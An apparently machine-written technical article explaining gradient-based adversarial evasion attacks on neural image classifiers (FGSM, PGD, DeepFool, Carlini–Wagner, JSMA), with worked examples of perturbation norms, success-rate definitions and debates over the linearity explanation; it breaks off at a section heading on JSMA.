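# Gradient-sign, saliency-map and projected gradient attacks on neural classifiers, compared by perturbation norm and sparsity

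## What an evasion attack is and how its size and success are measured

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. Unlike data poisoning, it leaves the training data unchanged. The idea is older than deep learning. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that spammers could get past linear mail filters by adding harmless words to their messages. About a decade later, groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy used a model's own gradients to compute the change to the input. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, gives two typical examples: malware whose code is modified so that a detector classifies it as legitimate software, and images that look unchanged to people but mislead a neural network.

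Three gradient-based attacks are standard tools. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every input feature by the same small amount in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns the input to an allowed region after each. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few features, often by a lot. Comparing them requires measuring how large the changes are and how often they work, and researchers use several measures of each.

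### The classifier, its gradient and the attacker

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers called features. For a greyscale image, the features are pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes one score per class, the logits Z(x), and a softmax function turns these into positive numbers F(x) that add up to 1. The predicted label C(x) is the class with the largest value in F(x). The notation Z, F and C comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016).

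The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log F(x)y, where F(x)y is the probability the network assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input instead. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), has one entry per feature, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that feature rises. If a pixel's entry is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss. For a perturbation δ, the difference between the altered input and the original, the estimate is

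L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL(x, y) · δ.

The estimate is good close to x and can be poor further away, which is the reason for taking many short steps.

Computing this gradient exactly requires access to the model. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. Carlini and Wagner call this assumption realistic because someone who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the altered inputs against the original. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should work even when the adversary knows how it works. They allow the defender a small secret, such as fresh randomness for each input,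 as long as the defender can replace it easily and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, C(x + δ) ≠ y, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t, so that C(x + δ) = t. The targeted task is harder, and how much harder depends on t. Carlini and Wagner tried every wrong class for each image and reported results for the easiest, the hardest and a random one. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, their attack always succeeded, with a mean Euclidean change of 1.36 for the easiest target, 1.76 for a random target and 2.60 for the hardest. On the same network and with a free choice of step size, FGSM always reached the easiest target, reached a random target 42% of the time and never reached the hardest.

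### Four measures of size

Researchers usually measure δ with an ℓp norm, ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), or a limiting case of that formula. An example of a perturbation to four features is δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

| Measure | What it gives | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed features | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
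| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |

ℓ0 measures sparsity directly by counting the features a perturbation changes. Strictly, it is not a norm, because doubling δ doubles the other three values but leaves the count at 2. For colour images, the count also depends on what is treated as a feature. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour channels changes, whereas in JSMA each channel counts separately. A pixel that changes in all three channels therefore counts as 1 under the first definition and 3 under the second.

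For any δ with n features the other three measures obey

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂.

The bound ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞ holds because the squared length is a sum of n squares, none larger than ‖δ‖∞². The two sides are equal when every feature changes by the same magnitude. FGSM changes features this way, except where the gradient is zero or the value is clipped at the ends of the scale. If only k features change, k replaces n and the bound tightens. In the example, the bound is √2 · 0.4 ≈ 0.57, just above the true length of 0.5.

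Because of the factor √n, a budget ε, the largest perturbation an attack may use, means little unless the norm is known. An MNIST image has n = 784, so √n = 28. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move every pixel by 0.1, which gives a Euclidean length of 2.8. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly, moves each pixel by only 0.0036, less than one step on a 256-level grey scale. That budget is also far below the ℓ2 perturbation of 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on average for a random target. The difference between the two norms grows with the size of the input. For the 299 × 299 colour images that the Inception v3 network takes, √n is about 518, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows a Euclidean length of nearly 52.

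Which perturbation is best also depends on the norm. Suppose a linear classifier computes f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₃ + 0.5 and assigns the label by the sign of f. At x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5) the score is −2.5. Adding the δ in the table brings the score to exactly zero, the boundary between the two labels, and no perturbation with a smaller ℓ2 norm reaches it. An attacker who wants the smallest ℓ∞ change would instead move the first and third features by about 0.36 each, and one who wants to change only one feature could lower the third by 0.625.

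None of the four accurately measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge for the three they use. These measures can be even less suitable outside images. Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 for binary features, and note that the size of a change to malware may hardly matter as long as the program remains harmful.

### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

A fixed-budget attack, such as FGSM or PGD, tries to maximize the loss while keeping ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest ‖δ‖p that changes the label. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, note that both problems are usually intractable to solve exactly, so practical attacks approximate the solution. Other attacks are often compared with two minimum-norm methods, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack.

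*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an untargeted attack of the same name that starts from the linear case. For f(x) = w · x + b, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is −f(x)w / ‖w‖₂², which again gives (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) for the classifier above. For a neural network, the algorithm replaces each class boundary with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The perturbation is lengthened by 2% to carry the input across the boundary. The search usually ends in fewer than three steps, but it is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

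The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack is targeted and takes much more computation. It minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g is the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target's logit, or zero once the target leads. The constant c weights g against the size of the perturbation. If c is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the perturbation grows, so the method searches for the smallest c that works. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, it writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises over w, which can take any value. In Carlini and Wagner's own comparison, using the easiest target for each image, the mean ℓ2 length of the perturbation on MNIST was 1.36, against 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 0.17 against 0.85.

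The choice of norm can change how large one attack's advantage over another appears, as DeepFool's results against FGSM show. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a mean perturbation of 0.20 times the image's ℓ2 norm for DeepFool and 1.0 times for FGSM, a factor of five. When they switched both the score and DeepFool's search to ℓ∞, the norm for which FGSM is built, the values were 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGSM, a factor of 2.6. Even that gap probably overstates DeepFool's advantage, since FGSM had to use a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of the data, while DeepFool could stop at a different distance for each image.

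### Success rate and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is its complement under some definitions but not others. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) divide the number of successes by the total number of inputs and define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate. An input that the model already gets wrong then counts as a success with a perturbation of size zero. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide only by the number of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

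An author's choice of denominator for the success rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose the same attack runs on 100 inputs against two models, and inputs that a model already gets wrong stay wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 95 | 60 |
| Of these, wrong after the attack | 57 | 30 |
| Success rate, correctly classified inputs only | 57/95 = 60% | 30/60 = 50% |
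| Success rate, all inputs | 62% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy | 38% | 30% |

Model B resists the attack better on the inputs it originally classified correctly, but model A has higher robust accuracy because it classified more inputs correctly to begin with. Under these assumptions, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack's success rate on correctly classified inputs. For A, this gives 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38.

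Errors on clean images also distort average perturbation sizes. Carlini and Wagner remark that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attack on the easiest wrong class needs no change for the other 20% of images. Their CIFAR-10 network had 80% accuracy, so if the mean of 0.17 included these zeros, the mean for images that needed attacking would be about 0.21. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they kept only images that the network had classified correctly. Averaging over successes alone introduces a different bias, because an attack that works only on the easiest images can have a small mean distance when its failures are left out.

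*Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection* (Sanchez-Matilla, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an untargeted attack as one that moves the label away from the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. The paper's four networks had accuracies between 48% and 58%, so many attacks that succeed by this definition could start from a wrong prediction, and some could even change it to the true label.

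A low success rate is weak evidence that a model is robust. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as *RobustBench* (2020) explains, since a better attack might find perturbations that this one missed. The attack may also have failed because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients are a poor guide to harmful perturbations that exist near the input.

### When two success rates are comparable

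Two success rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same perturbation budget, norm, target rule, model, test inputs, data scale, compute limit and denominator. Published comparisons often fail to match at least one of these.

The budget ε is the easiest to hold constant, but comparing results at a single value can still mislead. Dong and colleagues found that which of two defences did better against the same attack could depend on ε or on the number of iterations, so they plot accuracy against ε. A minimum-norm attack yields the whole curve from one run, because the success rate at any ε is the share of inputs with a distance of at most ε. For a fixed-budget attack, Dong and colleagues search for the smallest ε that works on each input. The median distance is the budget at which half the attacks succeed, so it gives one point on the curve. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness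 evaluation* (2019) reports model accuracy for ℓ∞ and median distance for the other norms, and neither measure can be converted into the other without the full curve.

Errors of scale are harder to notice. A budget of 8/255 on pixels between 0 and 1 is a budget of 8 on pixels between 0 and 255. In tabular data, analysts often standardise each column by dividing by its standard deviation, so ε = 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation, which could be an amount of money or a number of days. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, uses this ℓ∞ budget and presents it as a stress test rather than a model of what an attack would cost. Pixel counts similarly depend on input size. With random targets, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST (2% of the image) and 410 on ImageNet (under 0.5%).

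It is hard to compare attacks using equal amounts of computation. DeepFool needs a few steps per image, while Carlini and Wagner, when testing their method, ran 20 rounds of search over c with 10,000 gradient steps in each. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues argue that matching the number of iterations would not equalise computation, because one iteration may involve several passes through the model and some attacks restart from new points. They count every forward and backward pass instead. Implementations of the same named attack can also differ. They report that on CIFAR-10 one PGD variant, APGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, on a scale where 100% means matching the smallest perturbations that any tested attack found.

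## The gradient-sign attack on linear and deep classifiers

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature of an input by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, exist because neural networks behave too much like linear classifiers. For a linear classifier with two classes, no perturbation within the same ℓ∞ limit increases the loss more than the gradient-sign step.

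### The worst perturbation of a linear score

Adding a perturbation δ to any input x changes the linear score f(x) = w · x + b by w · δ = Σwᵢδᵢ. If the score is positive, the attacker wants to make this sum as negative as the perturbation budget allows.

An ℓ∞ bound of ε lets each feature change independently by up to ε. The score falls most when every feature with a non-zero weight changes by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score. The best perturbation is therefore δᵢ = −ε sign(wᵢ), which lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

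An ℓ2 bound, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, limits the combined size of the changes to all features. The change in score, w · δ, equals ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between them, so the score falls most when δ points opposite to w. Each feature then changes in proportion to its weight, and the score falls by ε‖w‖₂.

The ℓ1 norm counts a unit of change equally in every feature, so the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest absolute weight. The score falls by ε‖w‖∞. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out that if several features tie for the largest absolute weight, any split of ε among them is equally good.

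Dividing the score by ‖w‖₁, ‖w‖₂ or ‖w‖∞ gives the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, measured in ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 respectively. For w = (4, −3, 1, 0.5), these norms are 8.5, about 5.12 and 4. If an input has a score of 2, the attacker needs a perturbation of size 2/8.5 ≈ 0.235 in ℓ∞, 2/5.12 ≈ 0.390 in ℓ2 or 2/4 = 0.5 in ℓ1.

| Norm the attacker minimises | Perturbation that brings the score to zero | Its ℓ1 | Its ℓ2 | Its ℓ∞ |
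|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.235, 0.235, −0.235, −0.235) | 0.941 | 0.471 | 0.235 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.305, 0.229, −0.076, −0.038) | 0.648 | 0.390 | 0.305 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ℓ∞ solution is so dense because moving one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The fourth feature has a weight of only 0.5, but moving it by 0.235 still lowers the score by 0.118, about 6% of the total. Under ℓ2 the features share a budget, which lowers the score more when used on other features, so the fourth moves by only 0.038, and under ℓ1 it does not move at all.

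The ℓ1 solution in this example is also the sparsest possible, since it changes a single feature. Limits on the features can force the attacker to change more than one. If the first feature could fall by only 0.3, the score would still be 0.8, and the attacker would also have to raise the second feature by 0.267.

One formula covers all three norms and those in between. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, show that for p > 1 the best step in feature i has magnitude ε(|wᵢ|/‖w‖q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the steps are proportional to the weights. At p = 3 it is ½, so a weight eight times larger than another gets a step only 2.8 times larger. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the steps become equal. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the steps for all but the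 largest weight shrink to 0.

### From the linear score to FGSM

A neural network has no single weight vector. Close to an input, though, its loss is roughly linear in δ, with the gradient in the place of w. The attacker now wants to raise the loss, so the ℓ∞ solution is

δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

and the estimated rise in the loss is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. This perturbation is FGSM. On an image with a known label, the attack runs as follows:

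1. Run the network on x and compute the loss for the true label y.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the input to get the gradient.
3. Replace each entry with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to x.
5. Move any value outside the valid range back to the nearest valid value, and check the new label.

The attack takes one forward and one backward pass, plus a second forward pass for the check. Szegedy and colleagues' earlier method solved a constrained optimisation problem for every image, which made it too slow for large experiments or for use during training.

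*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) bounds the gap between the loss after a gradient-sign step and the largest loss within the budget. If the loss is smooth, this gap is of order ε², so halving ε divides it by about four. The bound is not very informative for large ε.

*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) makes the clipping in step 5 optional, and the 2014 formula does not include it. (The report's formula also omits the sign function, which, taken literally, would make each step proportional to the gradient, as in the ℓ2 attack.) Clipping can considerably increase the ε an attacker needs. Suppose the four-feature classifier above has b = 2.15 and the input is (0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7), with every feature clipped to between 0 and 1. The score is again 2, but the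 first feature can fall by only 0.1. A step of 0.235 now leaves the score at 0.54, and the attacker needs ε ≈ 0.356 to reach the boundary.

In the ℓ∞ attack, the clipped step is still the best one for the linear estimate among all valid inputs in the budget, because each feature's best change is independent of the others. This is not true of the ℓ2 attack, where a feature that hits its limit frees some of the budget for the rest.

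FGSM changes nearly every feature because the sign function discards the magnitude of the gradient, so an entry of 0.000001 gets the same step as an entry of 10. The only features that stay the same are those with a gradient of exactly zero and those the step would push out of their allowed range, such as a black background pixel with a negative gradient.

#### Where the step is exact

For logistic regression, the gradient-sign step is exact. With labels y = ±1 and loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), the gradient with respect to the input is −yσ(−y f(x))w, where σ is the logistic function. Since σ is always positive, the sign of the gradient is −y sign(w), which is the best ℓ∞ direction for attacking a linear score.

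The loss is nonlinear even for a linear classifier. In the example with y = 1 and a score of 2, the loss starts at 0.127. A step of 0.235 brings the score to zero, where the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693, so the true rise is 0.566. The linear estimate from the gradient is 0.238, which is too low by more than half. FGSM still finds the best perturbation because it uses the gradient only to choose a direction.

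#### The targeted form

To reach a chosen label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y: δ = −ε sign(∇ₓL(x, t)). The two versions give the same step when there are only two classes, but usually differ when there are more. With more than two classes, a step that raises the score of t can also raise another class's score by a larger amount.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried single gradient steps towards a chosen class on CIFAR-10, starting from random noise rather than from photographs. On average, the network assigned 75.3% of the resulting images to the chosen class. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% for airplanes. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to fall on datasets with more classes, because a step then has more chances of strengthening the wrong one. Starting from noise is also easier in one respect, since there is no true class to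 overcome. Carlini and Wagner's results on real digits, where FGSM never reached the hardest target, better indicate how the targeted attack performs.

### Why small steps add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from the precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not react to changes that small. But if a linear score has n weights with mean absolute value m, the worst perturbation within the budget ε changes the score by εmn. In the four-feature example, m is 2.125, and 0.235 × 2.125 × 4 gives the 2 points needed. For a fixed ε, the change in the score grows with the number of inputs.

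Changing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by one grey level changes the score by 784m/255, or about 3m. That is about three times the effect of changing a single average pixel from black to white. In a 299 × 299 colour image, which has 268,203 values, the same step would change the score by more than 1,000m.

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because the contributions of the individual features mostly cancel. If each feature moves by +ε or −ε at random, the sum of the contributions has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂, which is εm√n for weights of equal magnitude. On MNIST, the typical effect of noise is therefore 28 times smaller than that of the sign attack, although both perturbations have the same ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

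The growth with n assumes that m stays constant, but in practice m shrinks as n grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that standard training starts with weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps the network's signals at a stable scale. The effect εmn then grows as √n, so going from an MNIST digit to the 299 × 299 colour image would multiply it by about 18 instead of 342. The paper proves the √n rule for a wide class of untrained networks and tests it on trained ones by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √n. Training on attacked images weakened this growth, and enough such training eliminated it.

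Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the argument from dimension. The change in score grows with n, but so does the original score w · x that the attacker has to overcome, if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The ratio of the two therefore stays constant. They tested this by training linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, once on 28 × 28 images and once on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making 99% of the test digits fail took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. These are root-mean-square changes of 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so the attack was only slightly easier with 51 times as many features.

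These two enlargement experiments need not conflict. The score w · x grows in proportion to n only if the weights line up with the image, so that most products wᵢxᵢ have the same sign. A well-regularised linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s comes close to this, with weights that look like an average 3 minus an average 7. When the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the products largely cancel, and w · x grows more slowly than ‖w‖₁. This happens in untrained networks, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that trained networks keep the same scaling unless they are strongly regularised during training. High dimension makes a classifier vulnerable only if its weights are poorly aligned with the image in this way.

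### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to several models, including a shallow softmax classifier, which is the multi-class version of logistic regression, and a maxout network. Each hidden unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs, so the scores before the softmax are piecewise linear. The error rates in the table are shares of all attacked test images, including those the model misclassified before the attack.

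| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Maxout network after FGSM training | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |

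The attack raised the logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is exact for this model, so no other attack with the same ℓ∞ budget could have raised the error further. An input stays correctly classified under every perturbation within the budget if y f(x) > ε‖w‖₁, and otherwise the gradient-sign step puts it on or across the decision boundary. For the maxout networks, the error rates of 89.4% and 87.15% are only lower bounds on the error an attacker could cause.

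Applied to all 784 pixels without clipping, the step of 0.25 has a Euclidean length of 7, and people can see it easily. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are almost binary, either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. Whether people can read a digit is a fair test of whether a model should get it right. The paper's clearest example of an invisible change is a single ImageNet photograph, on which a step of 0.007 changed GoogLeNet's label. That step corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's own rescaling.

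The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is on a different scale from the MNIST budget because the CIFAR-10 images were preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The step was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked control models, which help to separate possible causes of the errors. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, attacked as a whole, had an error rate of 91.1%, so averaging over models did not remove the problem. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the images as well as their labels, had an error rate of 97.5%. A shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a confident answer only near learned reference points, had an error rate of 55.4%. Its mean confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered images, so its errors would be easy to flag by their low confidence, unlike a maxout network's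 errors made with 97.6% confidence.

#### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the attack for adversarial training. They minimized the average of the loss on the clean input and the loss on its FGSM version, recomputing the perturbation throughout training to match the current weights. For logistic regression, the perturbed loss has a closed form, log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y f(x))). The version printed in the paper has the wrong sign for y = −1. To be classified correctly under attack, an input must have a score on the correct side of the boundary by more than ε‖w‖₁. Enlarging the weights alone does not help, because ‖w‖₁ grows along with the score.

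Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% and also reduced its error on clean images. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had a clean error of 1.14% without adversarial training and 0.78% with it, averaged over five runs. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. The error under FGSM was 86.2% when each pixel moved by exactly +ε or −ε and 90.4% when it moved by a random amount up to ε. This is expected from the cancellation argument, because random noise rarely resembles the worst-case perturbation.

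The trained network also resisted FGSM examples made on the original network, misclassifying 19.6% of them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the original network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made on the trained one. All of these figures are for single-step perturbations like those used in training, and models trained this way can still fail against repeated gradient steps.

### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

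Before FGSM, the leading guess was that adversarial examples arise because networks are too non-linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that these examples lie in tiny pockets of input space, scattered among ordinary inputs as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues offered three observations against this. First, as they varied ε for one MNIST image of a 4, the network's logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range, whereas a tiny pocket would have ended quickly. Second, the RBF network, which is far from linear, was much less confident when fooled. Third, different models tended to make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both mislabelled an FGSM example made on the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks were both wrong, they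 agreed 54.3% of the time.

The last observation fits the idea that both models resemble one underlying linear classifier. A simpler possible explanation is that some digits look more like certain others, so any two competent models would agree to some extent. The lower agreement with the RBF network suggests that this resemblance between digits does not explain all of the agreement.

#### Linear classifiers without adversarial examples

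Tanay and Griffin showed that a linear classifier can have 10,000 input features and still have no adversarial examples in the usual sense. They made two classes of 100 × 100 images in which the left half was random noise and the right half was either black or white. A linear support vector machine separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person could not classify the resulting image either.

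They also question whether the MNIST and ImageNet results show the same phenomenon. The perturbation that fools logistic regression on 3s and 7s is visible and looks roughly like the difference between the two digits, while the one for GoogLeNet looks like fine-grained noise.

Their own explanation is boundary tilting. Real data fill only a thin part of the input space, so the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies close to the data without misclassifying any of them. For example, with two features, suppose the classes lie at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, and x₂ is always close to 0. The score x₁ classifies everything correctly, and its boundary is at a distance of 1 from each class. The score x₁ + 10x₂ gives the same labels on these data, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of 1/11 ≈ 0.09 now reaches the boundary. The large weight on x₂ caused no training errors because x₂ hardly varied. In their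 experiments, heavy regularisation prevented the tilt, while light regularisation allowed it and produced stronger adversarial examples.

This account keeps part of the linear theory, since the boundary can be flat. It also explains why some linear classifiers are fragile and others are not, which the original argument could not do.

#### Counting linear pieces along the attack

A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, is exactly linear within each of many regions of input space. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through input space crosses from one region to the next. It follows the line through the network layer by layer and marks each place where the input to some unit changes sign.

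They measured the density of linear pieces along the line from a test image to its FGSM example, dividing the number of pieces by the length of the line. They found many pieces, whereas a network that was linear over the whole attack would have only one. The density was also higher than along a random direction, with a median ratio between the two of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. A quarter of the MNIST ratios were at or below 0.99, so the difference between the directions is much clearer on CIFAR-10.

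Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linear explanation does not require strict linearity, so having many pieces would not matter if they all had nearly the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each later piece. The average error was above 250%, which they take as further evidence against the explanation.

That figure rules out a constant gradient, but FGSM doesn't need one. Its success depends on how fast the loss rises along the direction of the attack. Suppose the gradient at the image is (1, 1, 1, 1), so FGSM moves every feature up, and the gradient on a later linear piece is (4, −2, 3, −1). By Euclidean length, the second gradient differs from the first by 255%, yet the loss rises at the same rate along the attack because each gradient's entries add up to 4. With thousands of features, individual entries can change a great deal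 while their sum, weighted by the signs FGSM uses, stays large and positive. The measurements refute the strong claim that an image and its FGSM example lie on the same linear piece, but they don't show whether the linear estimate is a good guide to the loss along the line between them.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide evidence that it often is, at least for small budgets. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with six methods, some of which penalised the size of the gradient directly and some of which used attacked images. They then attacked each network with PGD at ε equal to 0.5% of the pixel range. A network's average gradient size almost determined its vulnerability, whichever training method was used. If vulnerability depended mainly on curvature, networks with equal gradients should have differed more. The budget was about 0.025 standard deviations of the data, an eighth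 of that in the 2014 CIFAR-10 experiment, and the relationship between gradient size and vulnerability may not hold at the larger budget.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained with DiffAI, a method that minimises a computed bound on the worst-case loss, had about a third as many linear pieces along FGSM lines as normally trained networks. PGD training reduced the number by a median factor of 1.48 on CIFAR-10 but slightly increased it on MNIST. Gradient size can explain why robust networks are sometimes more linear than normal ones. To first order, FGSM raises the loss by ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so a network with small gradients is safe from small perturbations even if its output is linear. The weakness would be better described as gradients that are too large for the network's margin than as too much linearity.

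#### What a successful attack establishes

A successful FGSM attack on a network proves that a misclassified input exists within ε of the original. The attack evaluates only the gradient at the original and the label at the perturbed input, so it doesn't show how the network classifies the points between them. A shorter step might also have worked. For a linear two-class score, every longer step in the same direction also works. In a deep network, a longer step can go past the misclassified region, so an image misclassified at ε = 0.1 might be classified correctly at 0.2.

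Researchers have not settled on an explanation for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, lists linearity and boundary tilting among several hypotheses and reports that none is universally accepted. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the linear theory does not easily explain why multi-step attacks beat FGSM. If the loss were linear throughout the allowed region, its gradient would have the same signs everywhere, and many small steps would end at the same point as one large step. Any gain PGD has over FGSM at the same ε therefore comes from the loss being nonlinear.

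## The saliency-map attack on a handwritten-digit network

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced JSMA, an attack that changes only a few features, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). They presented it in a targeted form and tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits. They measured a perturbation by the share of features it changes, and argued that changing fewer would help attackers with inputs such as malware, which are harder to alter than images.

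### The Jacobian and the loss gradient

The Jacobian has one entry for each pair of feature and class, whereas the loss gradient that FGSM uses has one entry per feature. The Jacobian's entry for feature i and class j is ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the network's output for class j changes as feature i increases. For an MNIST classifier with 784 input pixels and ten classes, the Jacobian has 7,840 entries.

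Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian the forward derivative because they compute it from the input towards the output, one layer at a time. Backpropagation gives the same numbers. The important difference from FGSM is that they differentiate the outputs themselves instead of a loss. The gradient in targeted FGSM combines all the classes:

∂L(x, t)/∂xᵢ = Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ − (1 − Fₜ) ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ.

A pixel can have a strongly negative entry here because it raises the target's logit, lowers the logits of likely rivals, or both. The entry alone does not distinguish these cases. The Jacobian has a separate derivative for each class, so an attacker can require both effects at once.

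The 2015 paper illustrates the use of derivatives with a toy network that learned the logical AND of two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. The input (1, 0.37) gives an output of 0.11, and (1, 0.43) gives 0.95, although both round to (1, 0) and should give 0. The derivative with respect to the second input is large in a narrow band around these points and small wherever either input is near 0. An attacker who knows the derivative can therefore concentrate on the inputs and features where a small change has a large effect.

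### Two conditions and the pair example

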